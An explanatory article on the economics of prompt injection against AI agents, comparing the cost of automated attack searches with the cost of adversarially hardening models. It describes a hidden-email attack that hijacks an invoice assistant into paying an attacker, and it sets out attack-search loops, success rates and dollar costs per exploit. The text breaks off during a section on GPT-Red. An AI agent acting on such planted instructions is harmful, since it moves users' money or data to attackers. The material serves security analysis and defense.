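# What near-zero attack costs mean for the offense-defense balance in agent security

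## What is an attack on an agent, and what is the offense-defense balance?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks, such as sending email, editing files or making payments. While it works, it reads text written by strangers, who can plant instructions in that text. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The attacker only needs to find wording that the model will act on, without stealing a password or exploiting a bug in ordinary program code. Software can now search for such wording automatically, often for a few dollars in model calls.

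A small firm might connect an email assistant that can pay invoices to its office mailbox and bank account. Its bookkeeper might then ask the assistant to pay this month's bill from the printer supplier. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that such a system runs. The model starts with instructions from whoever built the agent and from the user. It writes a tool call, which names a tool and the details to pass to it. Ordinary software executes the call and adds the result to the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next step. Then the loop repeats.

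The day before, an attacker sent the firm an email. It mentions printers and a bill so that a mailbox search will find it, and it contains a passage, perhaps in white type on a white background, telling the assistant to send a payment to the attacker's account. The bookkeeper never opens it. When the assistant searches the mailbox, it finds both the real invoice and the attacker's email, and both are added to its context alongside the bookkeeper's request. If the attack works, the assistant's next tool call is a transfer to the attacker. The payment software confirms that the call comes from an authorised assistant and sends the money. The assistant may well pay the real bill too and report the job done.

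(A forged invoice that the assistant pays because it looks genuine is a different and much older crime, and human clerks fall for it as well.)

Researchers test agents on almost exactly this case. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates a set of workplaces, including a bank where one of the user's tasks is to pay a bill stored in a file and one of the attacker's goals is to get as much money as possible sent to the attacker's account. Incidents outside the laboratory follow the same pattern. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) recounts how an attacker hijacked a coding agent through the title of an issue on GitHub, the code-hosting site, and got it to run the attacker's code. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft Copilot that meant an incoming email could make the assistant leak sensitive data without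 the user doing anything.

### Why planted text works, and how it differs from a jailbreak

Older software had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Programmers solved it with parameterised queries, which fix in advance what counts as a command, so the database never treats a visitor's input as one. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that language models can't be fixed this way. A model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates data from instructions. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" because an attacker can trick it into using powers that the attacker lacks. Training a model to favor some parts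 of its context over others helps, but he thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix the vulnerability.

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, as Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", complained in a 2024 post. In a jailbreak, a model's own user writes a prompt to get help that the developer trained the model to refuse. In a prompt injection, the user is honest and the hostile text comes from outside. Some writers also use the term "direct" prompt injection for cases where the end user is the attacker, as Chhabra and colleagues note. The bookkeeper using the invoice assistant is not attacking her own firm, so only indirect injection, through outside text, matters in that example.

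This difference affects how much effort an attack takes. A jailbreaker reads the model's reply and knows at once whether the prompt worked. Someone who emails another firm's assistant usually sees nothing unless money arrives, so it makes sense to practise first on a copy of the same product. Academic tests tend to assume that this practice goes well. Chen and colleagues, for instance, give their attacker the user's request and the harmless data around the injection, but acknowledge that a real attacker may know neither.

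Four parties have a hand in the outcome, apart from the bookkeeper who loses the money:

- The developer trains the model, and is normally the only one who can retrain it.
- The deployer builds or runs the agent. It decides which tools the assistant gets, and whether a payment to a new account needs a human's approval.
- The attacker needs only a way to put text where the agent will read it.
- The auditor tests the agent. The audit is independent if the auditor neither makes nor sells the system and can publish the result.

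Government bodies already do some of this outside testing. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests on agents that ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most auditors have black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and see outputs but can't see the model's weights or internals. Most attackers have the same access, so a search that takes fewer resources helps both groups.

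### Counting attempts

An attempt is one run of the target agent against one candidate attack. The attack success rate (ASR) is either the share of attempts or the share of test scenarios in which the attack works. ASR@k is the share of scenarios that the attacker breaks at least once within k attempts. In AgentDojo, a scenario pairs one user task with one attacker goal, and Debenedetti and colleagues count a success when the agent has carried out the malicious action.

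A model can look nearly safe when judged only by how often a fixed attack succeeds. Chen and colleagues tested a version of the open model Qwen3.6-27B hardened with an earlier method, Meta-SecAlign. A fixed, well-known attack succeeded in 2.2% of AgentDojo scenarios. An adaptive attacker, one who changes the attack after seeing how the target responded, got up to 800 attempts at each of 80 scenarios and broke 78.8% of them.

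An attack's measured success rate also depends on how success is judged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests gave an apparent success rate of 100% when the check looked only for refusal phrases, and 50% when another model graded the answers. Attacks on agents that move money are easier to score, because evaluators can check whether the transfer happened.

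How fast does the risk grow with repetition? Let p be the chance that a single attempt works, and suppose for the moment that attempts are independent, so that the result of one says nothing about the next. All k attempts fail with probability (1 - p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 - (1 - p)^k

If an attempt on the invoice assistant works one time in 2,000 (p = 0.05%), a hundred attempts give the attacker about a 5% chance of success. The attacker needs about 1,386 attempts for a 50% chance and about 5,990 for a 95% chance. A person typing each attempt by hand would probably give up long before that, but a script can run through them unattended.

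Real attempts are not independent, which can make retries more or less effective than independence would predict. They help less when some scenarios are much harder than others. CAISI tried attacks on five malicious tasks and found an average success rate of 57%. When its staff repeated each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%. If every attempt had the same independent 57% chance, the odds of failing 25 times in a row would have been below one in a billion, and the average would have risen to practically 100%. Evidently, attacks on a few of the tasks failed nearly every time, and retrying those adds little.

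The same thing can happen when the average success rate is 0.05%. If an attempt works 0.5% of the time against one firm in ten and never works against the other nine, the average is still 0.05%. But 1,386 attempts against every firm would break into nearly all of the vulnerable ones, which is just under 10% of the total, where the formula predicts half. The typical firm is therefore safer than the formula predicts, but this does much less to hinder an attacker who doesn't care which firm they break into.

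*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models how such unevenness affects ASR@k. Its data are on jailbreaks, but the same arithmetic applies to attacks on agents. The paper assumes that the chance of success varies from case to case according to a Beta distribution, a flexible distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. The share of cases still unbroken after k attempts then shrinks roughly in proportion to k^(-α), a power law in which α depends on how many very resistant cases there are. If α is 0.4, making ten times as many attempts leaves about 40% of the previously unbroken cases unbroken. Using 100 attempts per case, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. *Escaping Alignment* (2026)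 models the variation with a different distribution and finds no clean power law, so the exact shape of the curve is in dispute. On either account, the success rate at one attempt is a poor guide to the success rate over many. Against GPT-4.1-mini, for example, Feng and colleagues found that crude random changes to the text did worse than a more refined attack on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

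An adaptive attacker's five-hundredth attempt, however, is better than the first, because the software keeps the candidates that came closest to succeeding and rewrites them. People can also make attacks more effective by tailoring them. In a CAISI test, attacks that its staff and British colleagues developed against the specific model worked 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing attack.

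The defender may also notice the attack. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine their attack, and that defenders can spot them doing so from failed tool calls in the logs. If the deployer blocks the sender after 40 strange emails, the remaining 1,346 attempts will fail. But this only works against attempts on the live system, because an attacker who rehearses on a private copy leaves no trace in the victim's logs. The figure of 1,386 is therefore best treated as a reference point rather than a forecast for any particular agent.

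### The offense-defense balance

The term comes from the study of war. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, traces it to the political scientist Robert Jervis, who used it in 1978 to explain when states that want only to be safe end up threatening each other. Jervis asked whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar a rival spends on offensive forces. He separately asked whether it is better to strike or to wait, given the forces both sides already have. Where attack is cheap and striking first brings an advantage, even peaceful states have reason to arm and to act early.

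Writers on cybersecurity mainly adopted the first question, the comparison of costs, which is the one that suits agents. The second suits them poorly because a firm with an invoice assistant cannot protect itself by attacking criminals first. In agent security, the balance is therefore how much an attacker must spend to succeed relative to how much a defender must spend to prevent it.

Even in this narrow sense, the offense-defense balance is hard to measure. Lohn reports that scholars lean toward the view that cyberspace favors offense but have reached no consensus, and published estimates of what an offensive operation costs differ by a factor of a million. He also lists other things people mean by the term, including the damage done and the inconvenience of staying safe.

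Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, objects to looking at costs alone. She defines the balance by comparing the benefit of offense minus its cost with the benefit of defense minus its cost, and argues that it is meaningful only for a specific operation between specific adversaries. Her main case is Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's nuclear enrichment plant. She argues that breaking into computers is fairly cheap, but damaging the centrifuges required knowledge of how the plant ran. Most of that knowledge was in engineers' heads, and gathering it was the main expense. By her estimate, the operation probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, and it delayed the nuclear program by less than three months.

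An attack on the invoice assistant is a far humbler affair, but its cost divides up in a similar way, into four parts.

The attacker has to find an exploit, which here is a wording that makes this assistant send money. The search cost consists of model calls, perhaps a subscription to the same product, and the time someone spends setting up the search.

To deliver the attack, the attacker has to get the email to a firm that uses the assistant, past the spam filter, and into a task during which the assistant can make payments. The attacker pays for the search once and can spread that cost over many victims, but pays for delivery to each one.

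Attackers risk being caught because emails, logs and bank transfers all leave traces. The risk depends a good deal on where the attacker lives, because Lohn observes that many cybercriminals work from countries that shield them from their foreign victims.

To gain from a successful theft, the attacker has to get the money into an account they can empty before the bank reverses the payment. Other goals have their own version of this step, such as finding a buyer for stolen files. An attack can succeed by every measure in the previous section and still earn nothing. For example, one of the malicious tasks in CAISI's tests was only to send a harmless email to a stranger.

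"Near-zero" describes only the first of these costs, finding the flaw. Automated search replaces the skilled person who used to look for it. It might have replaced some of the hackers behind Stuxnet, but not the spies. Whether this shifts the offense-defense balance depends on how much of the total cost went to the search, and on how much the same search helps developers, deployers and auditors. The following sections examine both questions.

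## How do attackers automate the search, and what does one exploit cost?

Of the attacker's four costs, search is the one that software has largely taken over. In an automated search, a language model writes a candidate attack, the target agent runs with that text in its context, and a program checks what the agent did. In *METAPI*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) reviewed recent methods and found that the strongest share the same loop. They propose an attack, inject it, observe the result, update the attack and repeat. The methods differ mostly in how they update the attack.

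Someone who wanted to rob users of the invoice assistant would probably run the loop on a copy of the product, with a made-up mailbox and a fake bank account. The attacker model gets the user's likely request and the attacker's goal, and writes an email. The assistant works through the mailbox, and a script then checks the fake account to see whether the attack worked. Most early attempts fail, so a yes-or-no result would give the attacker model little information, and some systems grade the failures as well. MetaPI, Wang and colleagues' toolkit, has four grades: the agent never made the call the attacker wanted, it tried some other tool, it called the right tool with the wrong details, or it did exactly what the attacker wanted. If the assistant starts an extra payment but gets the account number wrong, the attack has nearly worked, and the next round starts from that email.

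These searches can be short. MetaPI stops after 12 rounds, and its successful searches took a median of 3 to 5.5 rounds, depending on the benchmark.

The loop works only if the attacker can practise. In *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection*, Hou, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out that a real agent may read the planted text only once, and that the attacker may learn nothing from the result. Their system, SAVOR, therefore learns beforehand. It draws general lessons from successes and failures on practice tasks, freezes them, and writes a single attack for each new task. SAVOR had the highest average success rate in all six pairings of two benchmarks with three target models, beating the strongest earlier method by 2.5 to 11.8 percentage points. So an attacker can do the expensive learning in private and still do well with one attempt. However, SAVOR was given the user's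 request in advance, which a criminal emailing a stranger's firm would have to guess.

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on Crucible, a public site run by the security company Dreadnode where people try to break chatbot-style challenges. Between February 2024 and March 2025, users solved 69.5% of the challenges on which they used any automation and 47.6% of those they attacked purely by hand. Only about one user in twenty automated anything.

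Part of that gap is probably due to skill, because users chose their own method and people who can automate an attack are likely to be better at the rest of the job too. The researchers also labelled any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated, so automation in these data partly measures persistence. Persistence clearly helped, since only 1.97% of individual attempts worked, and on the hardest challenge only 0.03% did, or about one in 3,300. When people working by hand succeeded, they were often faster, by about five times on some challenges that needed a creative idea. Most of the challenges did not involve agents, so the study is better evidence about repeated attempts than about hijacked payments.

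### Four ways to pay for a search

The simplest approach starts from scratch on each target, so it has no upfront cost but carries over nothing learned from earlier targets. PAIR and TAP, which researchers first built for jailbreaks, work this way. In both, an attacker model repeatedly rewrites a prompt based on the target's replies. TAP also follows several lines of rewriting at once and drops the weak ones.

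MetaPI, a toolkit that turns ordinary agent benchmarks into security tests, uses a PAIR-style loop. In this study, it produced 183 attacks on personal assistants, customer-service agents and command-line agents. A cheap DeepSeek model, deepseek-v4-flash, served as both attacker and target. The model calls cost about $65 in total, or $0.32 to $0.39 per attack depending on the benchmark. These figures cover recording the agent's normal behavior, choosing the attacker's goal and running the search.

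That price also counts attacks that fail. During the search, 135 of the 183 attacks succeeded, so each success cost about 48 cents. When Wang and colleagues reran the finished attacks in the full MetaPI environments, with no defense in place, between 44% and 50% succeeded, which raised the cost per working attack to about 76 cents. On the personal-assistant benchmark, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 were all harder to attack than the DeepSeek model, though the attack success rate against each stayed above 20%.

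In *Agent Against Agent*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) built PIMiner, which reuses lessons from earlier attacks instead of starting each search from nothing. After each batch of attacks, one model sorts the successes and failures into a library of written strategies. For each new scenario, another model picks the three most relevant strategies, and the attacker model gets up to ten attempts. The team trained the system against four models on 20 scenarios from AgentDojo and 20 from IPI Arena, a benchmark that grew out of a public attack competition, for a total of 160 searches.

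Running the target models cost about $20 in metered API fees. Everything on the attacking side ran on Claude Opus 4.7 through a Claude Code subscription. At list prices, that usage would have cost about $127, with $115 for the attacker model and $12 for the choosing and sorting. The whole training run used about $147 worth of model calls, or 92 cents per search.

The library also works on models that were not used in training. Within ten attempts, PIMiner broke 93.3% of 30 AgentDojo test scenarios when the agent ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 86.7% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 53.3% on GPT-5.1. It broke 40.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was one of the training targets, and only one scenario (3.3%) on Claude Opus 4.5. Most of these models are now at least a year old.

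On IPI Arena, PIMiner broke 28.6% of the scenarios against Sonnet 4.5 on the first attempt, while human competitors had averaged 1.0%. The comparison overstates PIMiner's advantage because PIMiner had already practised on the same model and on scenarios from the same benchmark.

A strategy library also lets a cheap model attack with what an expensive model has learned. When Wang and colleagues gave PIMiner's strategies to a plain PAIR attacker running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attacker's success rate against GPT-4o-mini on IPI Arena rose from 14% to 52%.

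*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) instead tries many different kinds of attack. It works through a list of 132 ways to construct an injection, grouped under 34 broader techniques. It starts with the benchmark's stock attack, then writes one attack for each item on the list and tries three rewrites of each one that fails. That is at most 529 attempts per scenario, with no prior training. Against AgentDojo agents running on Qwen3.6-35B, a mid-sized open model, the attacks succeeded in 42.9% of 946 scenarios.

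The sweep's successes covered 31 of the 34 techniques, and those of the best rival covered 22. Breadth matters to a tester because an agent that resists most techniques can still fall to one that nobody tried. The two researchers who built the sweep also wrote the list of techniques, so some of the lead may come from a list that favors their own attacker. When they compared equal numbers of successes from each attacker, the lead narrowed to 22.9 techniques against PIMiner's 20.4. They also measured how similar the attack texts were without using the list. The sweep's attacks were about as varied as PIMiner's when measured with one language model, but PIMiner's were more varied when measured with another.

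AutoPI can also run without the list and rewrite the stock attack up to 600 times. In this mode, it broke 68.2% of the scenarios but covered only 20 techniques. An attacker would prefer this mode because one working technique is enough.

The last approach, used by RL-Hammer, is reinforcement learning, which stores the lessons in the attacker model itself. The model writes many attacks, and the training software runs them and adjusts the model to produce more like those that succeeded. On InjecAgent, another agent benchmark, RL-Hammer succeeded in 96% to 100% of scenarios against three small OpenAI models, compared with 1% to 32% for PAIR and 8% to 54% for TAP. PIMiner reached 100% on all three. Wang and colleagues took some of these results from an earlier paper, and the methods did not have equal budgets, so only the large gaps are informative.

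Training makes these attackers expensive. It often takes tens of thousands of runs of the target, and PIMiner estimates that 10,000 runs against a model such as GPT-5 cost more than $100. An attacker trained on one model often does poorly on another, so switching targets can mean paying for training again.

CtH, short for "Climbing the Hill", tries to get around this by training one attacker against three increasingly tough targets: GPT-5 nano, then GPT-5.6 Luna, then GPT-5.6 Terra. The CtH team did not publish the cost. Damianakis and Psounis repeated one stage on their own hardware, with a local model as the target. They estimated that all three stages took about 90,000 target runs and would have needed about 78 GPU-hours with local targets. (A GPU-hour is one hour's use of a GPU, the type of chip that runs these models.) At a cent per run, roughly what the GPT-5 figure implies, the target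 runs would have cost around $900. According to Damianakis and Psounis, the CtH team lacked the budget for a further stage against the next, more robust model.

Training improves an attacker's first attempt. Against Qwen3.6-35B, CtH's opening attack broke 42.6% of AgentDojo scenarios and PIMiner's broke 31.9%, compared with 10.4% for the stock attack that AutoPI starts with. These figures matter most to an attacker who has only one chance at a victim. OpenAI's GPT-Red takes the same approach much further, using compute comparable to a full reinforcement-learning run for a frontier model.

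### From the price of an attempt to the price of a success

Damianakis and Psounis ran several attackers on the same machines, and AutoPI used the least compute per attempt, at 0.6 GPU-seconds. AutoDojo, another system that searches afresh on each target, used 2.9, CtH at least 4.7 and PIMiner 14.5. These figures include any training compute, spread over the attempts. They don't show what a working exploit costs, because an attacker that uses little compute per attempt may rarely succeed.

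Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, a paper on training models to spot jailbreaks that unfold over several messages, use a measure that takes account of this. Suppose an attacker tries N scenarios and spends b on each, on average. The total bill is N × b, and the number of successes is N × ASR. Dividing one by the other cancels N and leaves

expected cost per success = b / ASR

Miah and colleagues count b in conversation turns or attempts, but it can also be measured in dollars. Dividing b by the success rate matters because a defense can affect both. In one of their tests, an automated jailbreaker made an average of 3.5 attempts per request on an ordinary Llama model and succeeded 90.8% of the time, or 3.9 attempts per success. After the TRACE training, it made 8.0 attempts per request and succeeded 38.3% of the time, or 20.9 attempts per success. The training slightly more than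 doubled the average number of attempts per request, but it raised the number per success more than fivefold.

AutoPI's full sweep of AgentDojo occupied GPUs for about 96 hours in total, including time when they sat idle, and broke 42.9% of 946 scenarios, or 406. The target model ran on the same GPUs, so this covers both sides of the loop. The paper gives no rental price. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour:

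- Average spending per scenario is 96 × $2 / 946, or about $0.20.
- Expected cost per success is $0.20 / 0.429, or about $0.47.

At $1 an hour, each success would cost 24 cents, and at $4 it would cost 95 cents.

The cost per exploit rises as the search goes on. The first pass down the list, before any rewriting, took about 29 GPU-hours and broke 231 scenarios, at 25 cents each. The rewriting took the other 67 GPU-hours and broke 175 more, at 77 cents each. Most of the attempts went into scenarios that never broke. An attacker who will accept any victim can give up early on the difficult ones and pay less than the average, while one who targets a particular firm may have to pay far more.

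Damianakis and Psounis gave each attacker as much computing as AutoPI's full sweep used, which was 51 GPU-hours excluding idle time. To compare the approaches, the last column below divides the computing each attacker used by the number of scenarios it broke.

| Attacker (AgentDojo, Qwen3.6-35B) | Training beforehand | GPU-seconds per attempt | Attempts allowed per scenario | Scenarios broken | GPU-minutes per success |
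|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, full sweep | none | 0.6 | 529 | 42.9% | 7.5 |
| AutoPI, rewriting the stock attack | none | 0.6 | 601 | 68.2% | 3.5 |
| PIMiner | about 2 GPU-hours | 14.5 | 32 | 57.3% | 5.6 |
| CtH | about 78 GPU-hours | at least 4.7 | 41 | 84.1% | at least 3.8 |

The full sweep uses the least GPU time per attempt but the most per success. CtH needs about eight times as much per attempt, but it succeeds so much more often that it uses about half as much per success. That result depends on how many attacks its training time is spread across. The table includes only part of the 78 GPU-hours of training, in proportion to the number of attempts in this run. Including all of them would raise CtH's figure to about 7.3 minutes per success, close to the sweep's. Still, at $2 per GPU-hour, every figure in the last column comes to 25 cents or less.

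The attacks rarely worked against a stronger target. The researchers also attacked agents running on Claude Haiku 5.5, a commercial model that Anthropic has trained to resist injection, in 97 AgentDojo scenarios. The stock attack alone broke 4 of them, AutoPI's full sweep broke 6, and PIMiner and CtH broke 5 each. With so few successes, the difference between 5 and 6 isn't meaningful.

The cost figures for those runs exclude Anthropic's API fees, which were probably most of the total. PIMiner's training gives a rough estimate of those fees, since it cost $20 in fees for at most 1,600 target runs, or at least 1.25 cents per run. If runs on Haiku 5.5 cost that much, the sweep's 44,500 runs would have cost about $556 in fees, plus $24 for GPUs. The total comes to about $97 per broken scenario, roughly 200 times the figure for Qwen. The stock attack broke four of the six scenarios, so the search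 added only two, at about $290 each. On the same assumptions, PIMiner cost about $57 per broken scenario. CtH cost about $25, excluding its training, because it made fewer than 10,000 runs.

An exploit can realistically cost a few cents against an open model with no special protection. Against a hardened commercial model, the same tools cost tens or hundreds of dollars per success and fail in more than nine scenarios out of ten. That isn't near zero, though it is still small compared with what a fraudulent bank transfer could bring in.

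### What the bills leave out

All of these prices cover model calls or computing time for published searches. They exclude abandoned methods and crashed runs. MetaPI's $65, for example, is the cost of generating the final set of attacks, and doesn't include what the team spent on getting the toolkit to work.

Labor is probably the largest omitted cost. AutoPI's core is about 2,100 lines of code, and each new benchmark also needs an adapter. A week of a programmer's time at $50 an hour comes to $2,000, more than 13 times the cost of the model calls used to train PIMiner. A newcomer's first exploit might therefore cost a few thousand dollars, nearly all of it for labor. But researchers publish their tools. Anyone can download the trained CtH attacker without paying to train it, which leaves mostly the work of adapting it to a new target.

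Fitting an attack to a real target can be hard. A benchmark supplies the simulated bank, the user's request and a program that immediately reports whether the attack worked. A real attacker has to build or buy all of this. That's easy for some products. Wang and colleagues, defending PIMiner's assumptions, note that the software around several popular coding agents is open source, so anyone can set up a close copy. It's harder for an invoice assistant sold to small firms. The attacker could subscribe and connect it to a dummy mailbox, but wouldn't know how a given victim had configured it, what the bookkeeper would ask, or which payments needed approval. Damianakis and Psounis tell their attacker the user's task and allow it hundreds of attempts. They acknowledge that this favors the attacker and warn that their success rates do not estimate the risk to agents in real use.

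PIMiner used computing that would have cost $127 in API fees, but a flat-fee subscription covered it. A criminal can't rely on such an arrangement lasting, because a provider that notices the attacks can raise the price, limit usage or close the account. The attacker model may also refuse to help. In the MetaPI tests, GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded only 29% of the time as the attacker because it often refused to write injections, while the DeepSeek, Kimi and Claude models succeeded at least 50% of the time. Even the open model behind AutoPI refused some of the goals in IPI Arena, where 24% of the sweep's attempts produced no usable attack.

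### Falling prices

The price of model calls, at least, is likely to fall. Suppose, for illustration, that writing attacks of a given quality becomes ten times cheaper over the next year, as cheaper models catch up with today's best.

The $127 of Claude usage behind PIMiner's library would then cost about $13. Testing the attacks doesn't get cheaper in the same way. An attacker can switch to a cheaper model for writing attacks, but to break an agent that runs on Haiku 5.5, they have to test against Haiku 5.5 at whatever price Anthropic sets.

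How much an attacker gains from cheaper models therefore depends on how much of the spending goes to the attacker's own computing. On the estimates above, 96% of the cost of the sweep against Haiku 5.5 went to running the target. If the attacker's computing cost a tenth as much and the target's fees stayed the same, the sweep's cost per broken scenario would fall only from $97 to about $93. PIMiner spends far more on composing each attack and makes far fewer attempts, so its cost would fall from $57 to about $19. Attackers who put more work into each attempt therefore gain more from cheaper models, and a search with fewer attempts is also harder for a defender to notice.

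## What does it cost to harden a model, and how much dearer does an attack become?

By the estimates above, an exploit against an agent running on Claude Haiku 5.5 costs roughly 200 times as much as one against an agent running on an unprotected Qwen model. Much of that gap probably comes from training. Hardening a model means adjusting its weights so that it ignores planted instructions more often. The main method is adversarial training, in which the developer searches for attacks against the model and then trains the model on them.

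For the model behind the invoice assistant, one round might go like this:

1. The developer sets up a harmless task, such as paying the printer supplier's bill.
2. An automated search looks for an email that makes the current model pay an attacker instead.
3. The developer puts the best such email into the mailbox and writes down two responses. The good one pays the supplier and ignores the email, and the bad one pays the attacker.
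4. Training software adjusts the weights to make the good response more likely and the bad one less likely.
5. The next round begins with a new search against the adjusted model.

This is expensive because the defender has to run the attacker's search again and again. In ordinary training, a developer can prepare a file of examples once and use it throughout. Here the model changes after every round, and an email that fooled the old version may not fool the new one. Training on an email that no longer works teaches the model little.

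Chen and colleagues, who developed SecPO, hardened Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, in this way. They made 240 attempts on each of 19,157 training examples, or about 4.6 million runs of the model. They considered training an attacker model alongside the defender, but judged that almost infeasible outside the leading AI companies. They used PAIR instead, which let them run the searches for a whole batch of examples at once. Training took 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs, or 288 GPU-hours.

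At $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $576. The commercial Gemini models that wrote and graded the attacks probably cost more. The setup implies about nine million calls to them, which would cost $9,000 at an assumed tenth of a cent each. Hardening a small model from scratch would then cost around $10,000, excluding labor and failed experiments.

Reusing the results is far cheaper. Chen and colleagues saved the attacks they had found against Llama and trained a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, on them without a new search. This took 7 hours on 8 GPUs, or about $112 at the same rate. They have released the attacks, so anyone hardening another open model can skip the search, which is the most expensive step. The data also improved SecOPD, another training method developed by some of the same researchers. On simple text tasks, an adaptive attacker with up to 800 attempts succeeded in 86.7% of cases when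 SecOPD used its original data and 34.4% when it used the new data.

### The idea behind SecPO

Meta-SecAlign, the best earlier open defense, was trained on weak attacks written from a fixed template. Chen and colleagues argue that it also used the wrong loss, the quantity that training reduces. It used direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train a model on pairs of good and bad responses. DPO keeps the model close to a frozen copy of the original so that it can still do useful work. But the original follows injected instructions, so DPO also keeps the new model close to the behavior that the developer wants to remove.

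SecPO compares the new model's behavior with how the original model behaves on clean text. The ideal model would respond to a mailbox containing an attack exactly as the original responds to the same mailbox without it. Because the developer planted the attack and still has the clean mailbox, they can run the original model on it to get the ideal response.

The difference is easiest to see if a response pair's "lead" means the log-probability of the good response minus that of the bad one. Both methods minimise -log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(-m)), and they differ only in m:

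- DPO: m = β × (new model's lead on injected text - original model's lead on injected text)
- SecPO: m = β × (new model's lead on injected text - original model's lead on clean text)

Chen and colleagues set β to 0.1. Training weights each example in proportion to 1/(1 + e^m), so an example counts for less as m grows.

Suppose the original model's lead is -50 when the mailbox contains the attacker's email and +100 when it doesn't. Partway through training, the new model's lead on the injected mailbox has reached 0, so it gives both responses the same probability. Under DPO, m is 0.1 × (0 + 50) = 5, and the push has fallen to 0.7% of its full strength, so DPO has almost stopped correcting a model that might still pay the attacker. Under SecPO, m is 0.1 × (0 - 100) = -10, and the push is still practically at full strength.

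Switching the loss from DPO to SecPO adds almost nothing to the developer's costs, since it only requires feeding the original model different text. How much it helps depends on the model. On text tasks with 800 attempts per case, the attack success rate against Qwen with Meta-SecAlign was 93.7%. Adding strong attacks while keeping DPO lowered it to 60.9%, and switching to SecPO lowered it further to 13.3%. For Llama, the stronger attacks accounted for most of the reduction, lowering the rate from 89.1% to 29.2%, and the new loss lowered it to 12.3%.

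### What a successful attack costs afterwards

Chen and colleagues then put the SecPO version of Qwen through the same AgentDojo test as Meta-SecAlign, with up to 800 attempts at each of 80 scenarios. The attacker used a genetic search, which keeps a population of candidate attacks and has a language model write new ones based on the best. It broke 8.8% of the scenarios, compared with 78.8% for Meta-SecAlign, or 7 scenarios against 63. (All the agents also used a simple safeguard built into the benchmark, which repeats the user's request.)

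The average cost of a successful attack rose about sixfold, from $5.92 for Meta-SecAlign, which was already a hardened model, to $34.90. Successful attacks on the original Qwen model cost $0.88 on average, so the increase compared with no hardening was about 40-fold.

Even this understates the change, because the averages cover only attacks that worked. An attacker also pays for the failures, and against SecPO there were 73 of them, each using up to 800 attempts. Chen and colleagues report the cost and number of attempts only for successful attacks, but these are enough to estimate the expected cost per success:

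- A successful attack on SecPO took 227 attempts on average, so each attempt cost about $34.90 / 227, or 15.4 cents.
- At that rate, the 73 failures cost about 73 × 800 × $0.154, or $9,000.
- The 7 successes cost 7 × $34.90, or $244.
- The total is about $9,200, or $1,300 per success.

The same calculation gives $18 per successful attack on Meta-SecAlign and $7 on the original model. By this measure, a successful attack costs about 75 times as much with SecPO as with Meta-SecAlign, and about 185 times as much as with no hardening.

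Few attackers would make 800 attempts on a hopeless scenario, though. The median successful attack on SecPO cost $13.20, so four of the seven successes cost that much or less. An attacker who abandoned every scenario after spending $13.20 would pay at most 80 × $13.20, or $1,056, for four successes, which is at most $264 each. The last column below applies the same rule to each model, using its own median. The rule slightly favors the attacker, since nobody knows the best stopping point in advance.

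| Model behind the agent | Scenarios broken (of 80) | Average cost of a successful attack | Estimated cost per success, failures included | Cost per success if the attacker stops early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, original | 65 | $0.88 | $7 | at most $1.04 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, Meta-SecAlign | 63 | $5.92 | $18 | at most $6.40 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecPO | 7 | $34.90 | $1,300 | at most $264 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 | $8.64 | $340 | at most $23 |
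| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72 | $2.68 | $6 | at most $2.02 |

Meta-SecAlign barely changed the number of scenarios in which attacks succeeded, but it made each success more expensive. Attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 in almost as few scenarios as against SecPO, but they cost much less because most of the successes came early. The success rate alone would not show these differences in cost.

Any average here rests on only seven successes, and Chen and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 3.6% to 17.2% for SecPO's 8.8% attack success rate. The dollar amounts also depend on the attacker model, which in these tests was Gemini 2.5 Pro at its maximum reasoning setting. The team has since released a version of the search that uses cheaper MiniMax and DeepSeek models and covers all 80 scenarios for less than $200, even if every attack fails. If the cheaper attacker also broke seven, each success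 would cost less than $29 rather than $1,300, which would undo most of the increase from hardening. But unhardened models would also become cheaper to attack, so the ratio between the two costs should stay accurate for longer than either dollar amount.

### GPT-Red

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker model that OpenAI trained by self-play, against a group of defender models that were training at the same time. Chen and colleagues considered this out of reach for most researchers.

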